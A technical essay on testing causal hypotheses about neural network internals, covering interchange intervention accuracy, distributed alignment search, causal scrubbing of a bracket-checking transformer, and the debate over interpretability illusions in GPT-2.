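In practice, some swaps fail, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions that produce the output the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs, so this covers a million combinations of source and base. A score slightly below 100% is harder to interpret.

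Suppose the network treats 5 + 0 as 6 but makes no other mistakes. A source that begins with (5, 0) then gives the wrong output, and a source that begins with any of the other 99 pairs gives the right one, so accuracy is 99% if we draw sources uniformly. But setting *S* to 5 is an ambiguous manipulation. With *z* = 6, five of the six pairs that sum to 5 lead to an output of 11 and the sixth leads to 12, so accuracy for *S* = 5 is 83%.

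If the mistake were on (0, 0) instead, accuracy would still be 99%, but every attempt to set *S* to 0 would fail, because no other pair sums to 0. Uniform sampling also tests *S* = 9 ten times as often as *S* = 0, since ten pairs sum to 9. As with the averages over diets and shops, the score depends on a distribution over realizers the researcher chose, perhaps without noticing.

When source and base have the same sum, the algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing, so even a location with no influence on the output passes. In the adding task, the sums match in 6.7% of randomly chosen pairs. For a yes-or-no variable whose two values are equally common, the values match half the time, so an accuracy of 50% may mean that the location has no effect. Swaps between equal values can still reveal that realizers differ in their effects, but showing that the variable has an effect requires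 swaps between different values.

### An early test on language

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not". For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One can solve such problems by working out how each phrase relates to its counterpart in the other sentence and then combining the relations. For example, "angry baker" entails "baker" because every angry baker is a baker.

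Geiger and colleagues compared a network based on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, with an LSTM, an older design that they trained from scratch. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88% and the LSTM 46%. They wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned to calculate the relations between phrases.

Many pairs of phrases stand in the same relation, since the vocabulary includes 100 nouns and 100 adjectives for each position. The hypothesis therefore implies that BERT's internal states for all these pairs are interchangeable. For each of 14 intermediate variables and each candidate location, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried all one million combinations of source and base. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap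 succeeded, since they did not expect all the swaps to succeed. For almost all the variables, they found a location in BERT where this set contained a substantial share of the examples. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller.

Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location, but the interchange interventions worked at only a few, the best of which was in BERT's fourth layer.

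The training and the selection of sets limit what this result shows about BERT. Geiger and colleagues also trained the networks on the correct relations between individual phrases, and without those examples BERT's score fell from 88% to 55%. Finding that a network represents relations is less surprising when it was trained to output them. The researchers also required only that at least one swap in each set change the predicted answer, so a set could consist mostly of the easy successes described above. Because they selected each set for its success, the hypothesis holds on that set by construction. The size of the set is informative, but it does not show which new sentences the hypothesis would fit.

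### Learning where a variable is

A failed swap can mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two middle neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, mix the inputs, and the network outputs "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is positive.

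| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose we align the first input with *h*₁. Changing the first input to 1 in the base (0, 1) should make the output true. With (1, 0) as the source, *h*₁ becomes 0.94, the total is 0.08 and the output is true. With (1, 1) as the source, *h*₁ becomes 0.60, the total is −0.26 and the output is false. Under this alignment, "the first input is 1" has two realizers with different effects.

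The hypothesis is nevertheless correct. Up to rounding, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals the first input and −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ equals the second. Every swap succeeds if a researcher swaps the first combination and leaves the second alone. The two combinations are the original axes rotated by 20 degrees, so the ambiguity came from treating single neurons as the natural units. With total cholesterol, by contrast, researchers would have to give up the variable.

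In larger networks nobody can find the right rotation by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

1. Multiply the activations from the base and source runs by a rotation matrix.
2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

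The network itself does not change. Researchers then measure accuracy on swaps they did not use to learn the rotation, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). That paper also repeats the search with several values of *k* and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids the repetition with a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of coordinates. The remaining coordinates can hold other variables, or activity that does not affect the behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the method by allowing any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation.

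In their own experiments, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In the first, a network received two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs had the same relation, both equal or both unequal. DAS found one set of coordinates for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal". In the second task, a language model judged whether one sentence entailed another that differed by a single word. DAS found coordinates for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement, as "dog" entails "mammal".

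When they tried to divide these coordinates further, the results differed between the two tasks. The coordinates for entailment contained separate representations of the two words, so the model had represented "dog" and "mammal" there without yet computing how they were related. The equality network's coordinates had no such parts and encoded only whether the objects were equal. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a location in the adding network holds the sum or holds *x* and *y* separately. To find out, one has to test the location's parts.

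### Theory and benchmarks since 2023

Swapping a rotated coordinate in the two-neuron network leaves both *h*₁ and *h*₂ determined partly by the source and partly by the base. Because this does not set either neuron to a fixed value, it is not quite an intervention in the ordinary sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) extends the theory to cover such swaps. Ordinary interventions replace the rule that determines a variable, whereas the extended version allows any transformation of the old rule into a new one. The paper also gives exact definitions of *polysemantic* neurons, which help represent several things at once, and of degrees of faithfulness for hypotheses that hold only approximately. About a dozen methods of mechanistic interpretability, including DAS, can be described in these terms.

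Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods, since a common theory does not show which ones work best. In one of its two tracks, which concerns causal variables, a method has to find part of a language model's internal state that plays the role of a given variable. It succeeds to the extent that intervening on that part of the model has the same effect as intervening on the variable. The tasks are arithmetic with two numbers, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and working out who received something in a sentence. Mueller and colleagues also checked that the models could do the tasks, since there is little point in explaining a skill that a model lacks. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right, while GPT-2 Small got none.

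DAS did best at finding causal variables. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, did no better than the neurons themselves. The comparison somewhat favors DAS, because it learns from the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without reference to any hypothesis. Still, the result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that those features would be the variables a model computes with. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods not restricted to linear mappings brought substantial further improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

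The benchmark pairs sources with each base in advance, so every method is tested on the same pairs. This makes the scores comparable, but each score is still an average over those pairs.

### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a description of where the hypothesis succeeds. The method starts from inputs that the model answers correctly and connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. It then searches for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. This resembles the 2021 search for the largest consistent set, but Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, it gives some information about the kind of input for which the hypothesis holds.

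Their first example is a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate a logical formula, "*A* or *B*", where *A* is true only if two simpler conditions are both true. DAS found a location that seemed to contain the value of the whole formula, with an accuracy of 78%. The main bucket consisted of inputs for which *A* was false. For those inputs the formula has the same value as *B*, which suggests that the location contained only *B*. The accuracy supports this, because a location that contained exactly *B* would have an accuracy of 81% if *B* were true half the time and *A*, independently, a quarter of the time.

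The value "true" was ambiguous at that location because it had two kinds of realizers. If *B* is true in the source, inserting the source's state makes the output true. If only *A* is true in the source, the inserted state encodes that *B* is false, so the output is false when *A* is false in the base. Li and colleagues added *A* to the hypothesis as a separate variable, found a location for it with near-perfect accuracy, and applied the same procedure to an earlier location to split *A* into its two conditions. This recovered the whole structure of the formula, starting from only its output, and ruled out a different calculation that would have given the same answers.

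In the second example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten people, each filling a container with a drink, and was then asked who filled a particular one. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of prompts were connected. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three people and the last. Accuracy was 90% when Li and colleagues selected new prompts by this rule, and 98% when they used a classifier based on the model's internal features. Earlier work had already found that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this example mainly confirms that the procedure can find a known problem automatically.

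The third example is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for coordinates that represent the language spoken in a city, using a variant of DAS designed to leave other facts, such as the city's time zone, unchanged. Accuracy was only 14%, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. They conclude that the coordinates capture a few large language groups and do not represent language in general. Even this conclusion may be too generous, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so coordinates with no influence on the answer would also do well inside these buckets. The logic example has the same problem when *A* is true, since the formula is then true for every input. The stronger evidence there comes from the inputs for which *A* is false, where swaps have to change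 the answer.

With Li and colleagues' threshold, the procedure would miss a single bad realizer in the adding network. Suppose the network again represents 5 + 0 as 6, but other neurons subtract 1 whenever the input begins with (5, 0). Every ordinary answer is correct, so restricting the test to correct answers removes nothing. The ten inputs that begin with (5, 0) are connected only to each other, and the remaining 990 form a perfect bucket. But 98.02% of all pairs are connected, just above the threshold, so the search would put all 1,000 inputs in one bucket. A threshold of 100% would separate the bad inputs, but in a noisier network it might leave only very small buckets, which is why Li and colleagues relaxed it.

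Li and colleagues note that they have tested mostly simple hypotheses with one variable, and that a researcher still has to supply the first hypothesis. Large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Guarantees about an average

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, keeps the average but requires researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions it is taken over. A reported accuracy is then an estimate of the expected score under those distributions. For the adding network, researchers might state that they draw base and source uniformly from the 1,000 inputs. Testing all 19 values of *S* equally often would measure a different quantity.

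The choice can make a large difference. Asiaee trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and built smaller models that kept some of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test swapped the values of randomly chosen kept neurons between two images and compared the outputs of the large and small models. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best small model matched the original's output 99% of the time. At 50%, it matched only 69% of the time, and no other small model did better.

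The method also gives a margin of error. For a number of tests *n* fixed in advance, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

It therefore takes about 18,400 tests to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't hold if a researcher watches the results and stops when they look good, because a lucky run is then more likely to count as a success. So Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often someone checks them.

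The more efficient kind works like a series of bets against a proposed value of the average. If that value is right, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%, so a researcher can reject any value for which this happens. When nearly all tests succeed, the researcher can soon reject low values. For the small model with 99% agreement, this method needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, while a simpler sequence based on the formula above needed 1,141. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested how much of a behaviour returned when the activations of a few components called attention heads were restored. The estimates were 96% to 97% for groups of 3 to 13 heads, and 357 tests established at least 95% for the largest group.

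None of this shows whether the failures share a cause. The adding network that treats 5 + 0 as 6 also has an accuracy of 99%, and 64 random sources would miss (5, 0) about 53% of the time. Asiaee says that the method addresses how to estimate a score, not whether the proposed abstraction captures the causal structure. The method does let researchers concentrate tests on suspected failures and then reweight the results, so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. This helped find failures, but in one comparison it roughly doubled the number of tests needed to establish a high accuracy, from 64 to 131.

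A researcher who cares about realization independence could instead define a separate average for each value of *S*, or for each source pair, and report the lowest. Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted risk of error by the number of comparisons when scanning many components, and the same correction would work here. Averaging separately for each of 100 source pairs would take many more tests than a single average, but it would reveal that (5, 0) has an accuracy of zero.

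## A network that checks brackets: swapping activations that should be equivalent

If realization independence holds, replacing one realizer of a high-level value with another does not change the outcome. Interchange interventions test this only indirectly, because most of them change the high-level value. Causal scrubbing tests it more directly, because it only makes replacements that should leave every high-level value unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced the method and illustrated it with a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced.

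### Two tests for balanced brackets

A sequence is balanced if it passes two tests:

1. It has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
2. No bracket closes before it opens. Reading from the right, this means that the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

One could instead read from the left and check that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The two versions give the same result whenever the sequence passes the first test. Redwood's network seems to read from the right.

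| Sequence | Passes test 1? | Passes test 2, from the right? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `())(` | Yes | No | No |
| `()))` | No | Yes | No |
| `((()` | No | No | No |

The network is a three-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer has two attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. The network handles sequences of up to 40 brackets and classifies 99.99% of random sequences correctly.

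Based on earlier work on this network, the researchers hypothesized that head 0.0 calculates the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end. If the proportion for the whole sequence is exactly one half, the sequence passes test 1, and if the proportion exceeds one half at any position, it fails test 2. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of test 1 to the place where the network gives its answer, and head 2.1 carries the result of test 2.

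### One scrubbed run

The simplest version of the hypothesis concerns only the last three heads. A single run goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference sequence, such as `(())`. The correct answer is "balanced".
2. Replace the output of head 1.0 with its output on a random sequence that has the same result on test 1, such as `)()(`. Do the same for head 2.0 with another sequence, such as `())(`.
3. Replace the output of head 2.1 with its output on a sequence that has the same result on test 2, such as `()))`.
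4. Replace everything else that feeds directly into the answer with activations from an unrelated sequence.
5. Compare the network's answer with the correct answer for the reference sequence.

None of the three sequences in steps 2 and 3 is balanced, but the network should still output "balanced", because each head's output indicates a pass. Redwood's researchers averaged the results of 2,000 such runs.

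Steps 2 and 3 test realization independence. The outputs of head 1.0 on all sequences with equal counts are realizers of "passes test 1", and step 2 picks one at random. Swaps like these would also succeed if the heads had no influence on the answer, so step 4 is necessary. With everything else randomized, information about the reference sequence can reach the answer only through the three heads.

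In step 4, Redwood Research uses activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. When researchers say that a component does not matter, they usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the particular input. The network might still need those activations to have a normal size or to vary normally, so setting them to zero or to their average could change its behaviour even if the hypothesis is right.

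The procedure is recursive for more detailed hypotheses. Suppose heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the result of test 1 from head 0.0. After choosing a sequence for head 1.0, the researchers choose another sequence with the same test result and use it for the part of head 0.0's output that head 1.0 reads. They repeat this process back towards the input. Each route through the network has its own sequences, so head 0.0 can send head 1.0 activations from one sequence and head 2.0 activations from another. The most detailed hypothesis mixed up to 51 sequences in one run.

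### Scores for successive hypotheses

The researchers measured performance by the network's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A confident mistake therefore costs much more than a hesitant one. They converted the loss to a score,

score = 1 − (scrubbed loss − ordinary loss) / (loss with shuffled answers),

so that 100% means scrubbing did no harm and 0% means the answers were no better than the network's answers to other, randomly chosen sequences.

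| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no scrubbing | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry test 1, and head 2.1 carries test 2 | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| B, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| B, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
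| B, plus both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Hypothesis A fails because of sequences like `)()(`. Head 2.0 treats any sequence that starts with a closing bracket as unbalanced, even if the counts are equal. "Passes test 1" therefore has realizers with different effects, and inserting an activation from a sequence like `)()(` pushes the answer for `(())` towards "unbalanced". Hypothesis B redefines the variable to fix this, which cut the loss on balanced sequences from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers noted that the score of 88% would not by itself have shown that A needed correcting.

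Head 2.1 was harder to explain. The hypothesis was that the only thing that matters about its input at each position is whether the sequence passes test 2 there. To test this, the researchers drew a separate sequence for each of up to 40 positions. But a sign of failure at one position is enough to make head 2.1 mark the sequence as unbalanced. If 2% of the inserted activations carried a misleading sign of failure, 55% of runs with 40 positions would contain at least one. A hypothesis that is nearly right about each variable can do badly when all of them vary together.

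The first attempt scored 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced sequences. Part of the problem was that head 0.0 also gives some weight to the brackets before each position, so it does not calculate the exact proportion in the hypothesis. Adjusting the proportion raised the score to the 84% in the table.

The researchers also got 84% in a way they considered illegitimate, by keeping the original proportion but splitting the activation at each position into parts and drawing each part from a different sequence. This more detailed hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but mixing the parts diluted the misleading signs of failure. The new hypothesis also allows all the parts to come from the same sequence, and the score is still 77% when they do. The researchers suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging of the permitted swaps, which is closer to what realization independence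 requires than averaging over random swaps.

### Interpreting a score

The scores depend heavily on which loss counts as 0%. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. If that loss counted as 0%, hypothesis B would score about 48% instead of 93%, hypothesis A would score about 9%, and the most detailed hypothesis would score below zero. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed network's loss is high because it often gives a high probability to the wrong answer. It still answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis does capture something about the network.

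A few months after publication, one of the researchers regretted thinking these numbers were easy to interpret. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author who may be the same person, said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field. Redwood had also studied how a small language model continues repeated phrases. The usual simple explanation scored only 35%, and the researchers had to complicate it considerably to reach 86%. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can fully explain a non-toy network, and recommends judging research on a network's internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing.

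Even a high score can be misleading, partly because scrubbing compares the network's average performance before and after the swaps, so errors can cancel. If a network is right on half its inputs, a scrubbed version could be right on the other half instead and have the same average. This is not a danger with the bracket network, which makes almost no mistakes, so any new mistake raises its loss. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem with circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour. One circuit that researchers built by hand recovered 95.6% of the full model's average margin between right and wrong answers, but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors.

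A hypothesis can also be too fine-grained to test. If every difference between inputs counts as relevant, an activation can only be replaced with itself, and the score is automatically 100%. Each high-level value then has a single realizer, so realization independence holds trivially. Less extreme hypotheses have a similar problem when few inputs share the relevant feature. For example, a collection of web pages may contain only one text with a certain name in three particular places.

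The results of scrubbing also depend on the data. If every sequence with equal counts in Redwood's data had started with an opening bracket, hypotheses A and B would have permitted the same swaps, and the researchers could not have told them apart. In general, scrubbing cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis may also seem to explain all of the network's performance even though it ignores components that suppress a rule of thumb when the rule would give the wrong answer. This can happen if the data contain only cases where the rule works, because those components then only reduce performance.

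In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial systems whose workings they already knew. The method identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but they also found limitations.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing and interchange interventions with the same general theory, but the two tests can give different results for the same hypothesis. Scrubbing uses the high-level algorithm only to decide which inputs are equivalent. An algorithm that gives the wrong answer for every bracket sequence still sorts the sequences into the same two groups as a correct algorithm, so both get the same scrubbing score. Interchange intervention accuracy would fall from 100% for the correct algorithm to zero for the wrong one, because it compares the network's answers with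 the algorithm's.

Interchange interventions can also refute a hypothesis that is too fine-grained for scrubbing because no two sequences count as equivalent. If a component is supposed to hold the whole sequence, and nothing else affects the answer, replacing its activations with those from another sequence should produce the other sequence's answer.

Scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary interchange intervention in one respect. An ordinary intervention on head 0.0 sends the same replacement to every later component, whereas scrubbing can send different realizers of the same value to heads 1.0 and 2.0. It can therefore find failures that occur only when the two heads receive activations from different sequences. This takes a lot of compute, because the number of separate routes can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

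Both tests measure only the network's final behaviour, so an algorithm can pass them even if it includes steps the network does not perform, as long as those steps do not affect the answer. Full causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to agree, but checking that requires a realization map τ, which the researcher would have to specify or learn. Scrubbing and interchange interventions avoid this by using activations produced by actual inputs.

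### Resampling tests in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent study of brackets, realization independence fails in a way that depends on the length of the text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most connections between neurons to be zero. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The model's circuit for this task detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

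The average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one among 10. A short nested list and a long one therefore both realize "nested" but have different effects. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A scrubbing test that used only short lists would have missed the problem. Redwood's network also relies on a proportion, but it compares the proportion with one half, which indicates equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a sequence of any length.

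Gao and colleagues divide causal scrubbing into two requirements:

1. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable.
2. Any activation that supposedly does not matter must be replaceable with any value it takes on the training data.

Their circuits meet the first requirement on some tasks but not consistently. They used average activations for the second because early results suggested that the test would be much harder to pass with random ones. They argue that this compromise is reasonable because unusual activations should harm a model much more often than they help it. They also checked that removing the circuit ruined performance, but they accept that full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

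Resampling has become common in circuit research, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) attributes this to causal scrubbing. Many of these studies test only the second requirement, by replacing everything outside a circuit and checking whether the circuit still works. This does not show that different realizers inside the circuit are interchangeable.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that even this more limited test can favour the wrong circuit. They scored each circuit by replacing all activations outside it with activations from other inputs, then measuring how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. They also checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among same-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models, the circuit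 with the better score agreed with the full model less often than the other in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

Some of these reversals are unsurprising, because the two measures differ. A small change in probability can alter the answer when two options are close, while a large change may not when they are far apart. But the replaced activations also contribute to the reversals. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original activations in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

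The type of replacement made a large difference. In one task, a model completes a range of years with a later year. Among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing a known one, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. Resampling had the lowest rate in all fourteen tasks, which supports Redwood's preference for it. However, Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which probably gave it an advantage.

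*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for evaluating circuits that reports results for several kinds of replacement, because the choice can reverse the ranking of methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also measures how much its results change with the replacement. Spirtes and Scheines gave similar advice about total cholesterol.

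## Indirect objects in GPT-2: realizers that do not occur naturally

Resampling inserts activations that a network produced on a real input. But if researchers replace only part of a component's activations, the old and new parts can form a state that no input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such states can make a variable seem to be in a part of a network that does not use it.

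Their main example is GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that the model finds the repeated name and predicts the other one. On this account, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The position of the repeated name is therefore a high-level variable with two values, and different sentences give different realizers of each value.

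### Replacing one direction

A variable with two values might need only one number to represent it. Makelov and colleagues therefore looked for a single direction in the activations, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where a variable is from the effects of swaps. A direction is a vector **v** of length 1, and a state's coordinate along it is the dot product **v**·**h**. To patch a base state **h** from a source state **s**, one changes that coordinate and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

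patched state = **h** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**h**)**v**.

The problem arises even in two dimensions. Suppose a component has two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the rest of the network receives input only from *h*₂. The component's natural states are (−1, 0) when the repeated name comes first and (1, 0) when it comes second. Then *h*₁ is *causally disconnected*, because changing it never affects the output. *h*₂ is *dormant*, because changing it could affect the output, but it is 0 on every sentence, so the component contributes nothing to the answer.

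Now patch (−1, 0) from (1, 0) along the direction (1, 1)/√2:

1. The two states' coordinates along this direction are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2.
2. Multiplying the direction by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the base state gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

*h*₂ is now 1, so the output changes. Patching in the opposite direction gives (0, −1) and changes the output the opposite way. The component seems to represent name position, yet replacing its whole state (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect.

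If this direction represented name position, the realization map would be τ(**h**) = *h*₁ + *h*₂, up to a constant factor. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then realize the value 1. But *h*₂ is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so realization independence fails. A researcher who only patches along this direction would not notice the failure, because every patch that changes the value gives (0, 1) or (0, −1), and neither state occurs naturally.

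Intervening along a direction at an angle α to the *h*₁ axis would change *h*₂ by 2 cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to mix the disconnected and dormant directions equally.

### Name position in GPT-2

Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains an MLP block, in which 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction for name position in this MLP, and another just after it in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

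They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction eliminates the average preference, and a larger reduction reverses it. They also counted how often the model's prediction changed to the wrong name.

| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
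| MLP: disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, the connected part is the part of the direction that can change the 768 outputs. For the residual stream, it is the part that three of the name-copying heads read.

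The MLP results match the two-dimensional example. Most of the effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, although that part has no effect by itself. Replacing all the activations slightly strengthens the right answer. The connected and disconnected parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture expected from the example. The residual-stream direction, however, works almost as well without its disconnected part.

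The MLP's training seems to matter little. When Makelov and colleagues calculated a patch's effect using random weights instead of the MLP's own, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The same problem can affect searches for stored facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the location the model gave for a landmark, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part of each direction.

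The component in the two-dimensional example can also be described as containing two representations of name position that always cancel in the natural states. The output *h*₂ is half the sum of *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₂ − *h*₁, which in the natural states are 1 and −1, or −1 and 1. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the first and leaves the second unchanged. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible for GPT-2 but think it unlikely. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and it would have to occur in every MLP that contains such a direction, even one with random weights.

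### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should find them. They also argue that the test based on the connected part can reject a correct answer.

Their counterexample uses a three-neuron network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. An input *x* produces the state (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues regard *h*₃ as the neuron that carries the input to the output. There are two ways to make the output 5 when the input is 1:

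- Patching *h*₃ from the state for an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5).
- Patching from the same state along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which produces 5 with the help of the dormant neuron *h*₂.

The connected part of the *h*₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so *h*₃ would wrongly qualify as an illusion under the test.

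However, this result depends on the vector's length, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the connected part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so *h*₃ passes. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. But the rescaled test is no use in this network, because the direction through *h*₂ passes too. The output depends on a single combination of neurons, so the connected parts of both directions lie on the same line. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

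Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. They obtained almost the same accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, but regard 4% as a failure to find anything. The other measure, how much of the preference for the right name a patch removes, can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest going to the wrong name, it removes about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component is important if patching it removes half the preference, even if this rarely changes the answer alone. GPT-2's usual preference is also much stronger than the one in this example, with odds of about 33 to 1.

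The criticism of the experiments on facts is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. With only one pair to fit, DAS can succeed by finding any direction that produces the source's answer, and we have no reason to expect that direction to work for other facts. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design.

The two groups mostly agree about what the patches do but disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. Makelov and colleagues want to know which directions the model uses when it completes a sentence normally, so to them a pathway that only a patch can activate is misleading. Wu and colleagues want to describe the network's causal structure under a given set of interventions, including pathways that are normally dormant.

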